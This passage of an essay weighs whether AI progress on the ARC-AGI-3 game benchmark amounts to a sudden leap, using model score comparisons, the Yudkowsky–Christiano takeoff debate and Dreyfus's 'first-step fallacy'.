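After allowing for all this, the rise still looks fast, but it contains no single leap. This can be checked by comparing the odds, meaning the score divided by the gap between it and 100%. Odds are suitable here because the same amount of progress moves a percentage very little near 0% or 100%. The odds rose by a factor of 3.5 from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8, then by factors of 5.5, 5.1 and 3.9 over the next three steps, which ended with Astra in the standard harness. By this measure Astra was one more step of the usual size, although ARC Prize calls it a "step-function change". Only the score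 with the provider adapter stands out, and a good part of that came from better memory. Claude models of the Fable class, at around 20%, also fall between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

The recordings show the same progression in what the models understood. Opus 4.7 often confidently mistook the game for a different one. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as seeing objects and systems where Opus 4.7 had seen pictures, but still committing to a wrong intermediate goal. According to Alberto, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always worked out the main rules but failed when it had to combine them in a long plan. Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections, and Astra kept a compact notation for whole games. Each model got further before it went wrong, but the early improvements barely raised the score, because a player who understands most of a game but never finishes a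 level gets no points.

### All or nothing within a game

The foundation's testers noticed a different kind of abruptness, a "binary-like pattern" in which a leading model plays about as efficiently as a person once it has grasped a game.

This would make sense if understanding a game meant having a compact model of its rules. A player can plan moves in advance with such a model but otherwise has to try moves to see what works, so there isn't much in between.

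However, the foundation could be exaggerating the pattern by stopping every attempt at five times the human number of actions, which removes the slowest successes from the data. When Karten allowed up to 10,000 actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro did succeed slowly, averaging 15 times the human number. The testers accept that brute-force play produces slow successes like these, and they limit their claim to leading models. But a model can also understand only part of a game. In a game of mirrored movement, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a correct reading of the rules, and on the second it found the new rule, a movable mirror line, at step 227. It then began to assume nonexistent rules about punching holes, as ARC Prize's own analysis describes.

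momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, argues that the measure itself is nearly binary and amounts to asking whether a system matches the best human. That goes too far. The comparison is now with the median successful player, and a model that takes one and a half times as many actions on a level still earns 44%. By OpenAI's estimate the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which would be a strange result for a measure with only two outcomes.

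Between September and November the foundation published ARC-AGI-3 scores for 15 models. Six scored above 96%, seven scored about 10% or less, and only two were in between. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, while Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released nine days later, scored 2.8%. On ARC-AGI-2 the two were only 23 points apart. As in the 20-step calculation, a moderate difference in reliability could produce a very large difference in the score, because a game has at least six levels and each needs many correct inferences in a row. The scores therefore may not reflect a threshold in ability, although they look like one and resemble the pattern that Wei and colleagues found across model sizes. The high scores may also depend on the companies' own memory tools, which smaller developers may not have.

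### Apes, people and rockets

Arguments for a sudden change in the world often start by comparing humans with apes. A human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. The two lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which gave evolution little time to redesign the brain. Yet humans have built spacecraft and walked on the moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks to fish for termites.

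In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and elsewhere, Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this comparison as evidence of a threshold of generality. Human ancestors didn't survive by building rockets, so evolution can't have given people a special ability for it. It gave them an ability general enough to cover both rockets and spears. Chimpanzees, just below the threshold, made no partial progress toward spaceflight. If machines face a similar threshold, a modest improvement by the usual measures could let them learn almost any subject, and tests of weaker machines would give little warning. Yudkowsky also expects such a machine to improve itself, which is the intelligence-explosion argument. But a threshold of generality could exist even if self-improvement soon ran into diminishing returns.

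Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, answered in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for being good at technology. When making tools and passing on knowledge became advantageous, the brain improved quickly because it had not been optimized for these abilities and many easy improvements were available. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful, and they make easy improvements as soon as they find them. Christiano therefore expected that before anyone builds an extremely capable machine, people will already be using a slightly worse one.

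Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. Growth in recent decades has been about 3%, which doubles output in about 23 years. So even the takeoff Christiano called slow would be faster than any growth in economic history. As of late 2026, neither doubling has begun.

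The comparison with apes has another weakness. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains like ours did not farm. Much of the difference between what chimpanzees and modern humans can do comes from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on. So if humans crossed a threshold, no sudden change followed. This is only limited reassurance about AI, because a language model starts with a large part of that knowledge in its training text and would not have to wait for it to accumulate.

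Events so far fit Christiano's picture in one respect. Every leading model has had slightly worse predecessors, and people put those to work. But AI systems can go from slightly worse than people to better than people quickly. On 24 July the best official ARC-AGI-3 score was 30.2%, well below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester. Forty days later Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The comparison with people is rough, because the estimate for them comes from the public games and the models' scores come from private ones. Anyone who put off planning until machines reached the human average on these games had almost no time left to plan.

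The technical report for ARC-AGI-3 gives a reason to expect a more piecemeal change in the economy. According to the report, reasoning models automate a field when they know enough about it and a computer can check their answers exactly. Providing the knowledge and the checks is expensive, so companies will do it field by field, starting with the most profitable. By this reasoning, programming and mathematics were automated early because their results are easy to check, and running a kindergarten will be automated late.

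Whether that holds depends on how a model gets good at a new field. If it needs separate data and checks for each one, there will be a long series of local changes. If it can learn an unfamiliar field roughly as a capable newcomer does, from a short briefing and some practice, many fields could change together, which is what an observer would see if models crossed Yudkowsky's threshold. The leading models' ability to work out new games is some evidence for general learning. The smaller improvement on Witness suggests that much of this ability still depended on the type of game.

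### Is it all one path?

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how abrupt the change will be, but both assume that improvements in AI are steps toward it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied this for most of his career. He described a "first-step fallacy", the belief that every improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuum that ends in human-like intelligence. In his view, people who believed this kept running into the problem of common sense, which they had not expected. Mitchell's 2021 list of reasons why people underestimate how hard AI is begins with the same fallacy.

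The reasoning was a fallacy in the cases they had in mind. Deep Blue was a large improvement in chess programs, but it brought nobody closer to a machine that could follow a children's story. If understanding requires something the present line of work doesn't build toward, rising scores don't measure how far away it is. The ability might never come from this work, or it might come abruptly when somebody finds what is missing, with no warning in the earlier scores.

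Language models fit this objection less well than chess programs did. Developers extended much the same kind of system from text to grid puzzles and then to games without instructions, while it also got better at mathematics and programming. This looks like a continuum, at least for tasks on a screen. Yet in July GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and scored only 7.8% on the games, so a high score on one test did not guarantee even a moderate score on its successor. Developers closed that gap within two months, partly with better memory. Dreyfus would presumably have asked which obstacle comes next. Work without a fixed goal or quick feedback, such as Epoch AI's research tasks, is a good candidate.

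### Which day would it be?

Flexible conceptual understanding covers many domains, and an AI system with uneven abilities reaches the human level in each at a different time. Chess programs took about 30 years to go from beating casual players to beating the world champion. OpenAI's o3 passed ordinary people on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, and Astra did so on the ARC-AGI-3 games in September 2026. Machines may have reached the human level in understanding new novels but perhaps not yet new films, and they haven't reached it in working in unfamiliar kitchens. The date given for the arrival of flexible concepts will therefore differ by years depending on whether it requires the human level in one domain or in all of them.

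The technical report objects to the phrase "jagged intelligence". It treats models' uneven abilities as a sign that they are good where developers have trained them and poor elsewhere, whereas it considers people's reasoning independent of their knowledge of a field. That contrast is too strong, since a brilliant lawyer may reason badly about engines. But if the report is right about models, developers could fill in gaps one at a time for decades without producing a general ability, and closing the last gap would have no special significance. If the gaps instead have a common cause, such as poor long-term memory, fixing it could close many of them at about the same time, and people could then date the change.

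The way companies release models makes changes look more sudden than they are. Training adjusts a network in millions of small steps, but the public sees only the finished models, which come out a few times a year. People who tried a chatbot in 2023 and came back in 2026 would notice one enormous change that daily users had seen as a dozen smaller ones.

The date when models caught up with people is open to dispute even for ARC-AGI-3, which has an exact scoring formula. Models caught up with the average human tester on 2 September 2026 using the standard harness. They reached a nearly perfect score the same day using the provider adapter, but still haven't done so with the standard harness. On the public games, with other people's harnesses, they may have caught up in the summer. OpenAI presented Astra as belonging to the age of AGI, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a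 harness, not the model* quotes Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, as saying that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".
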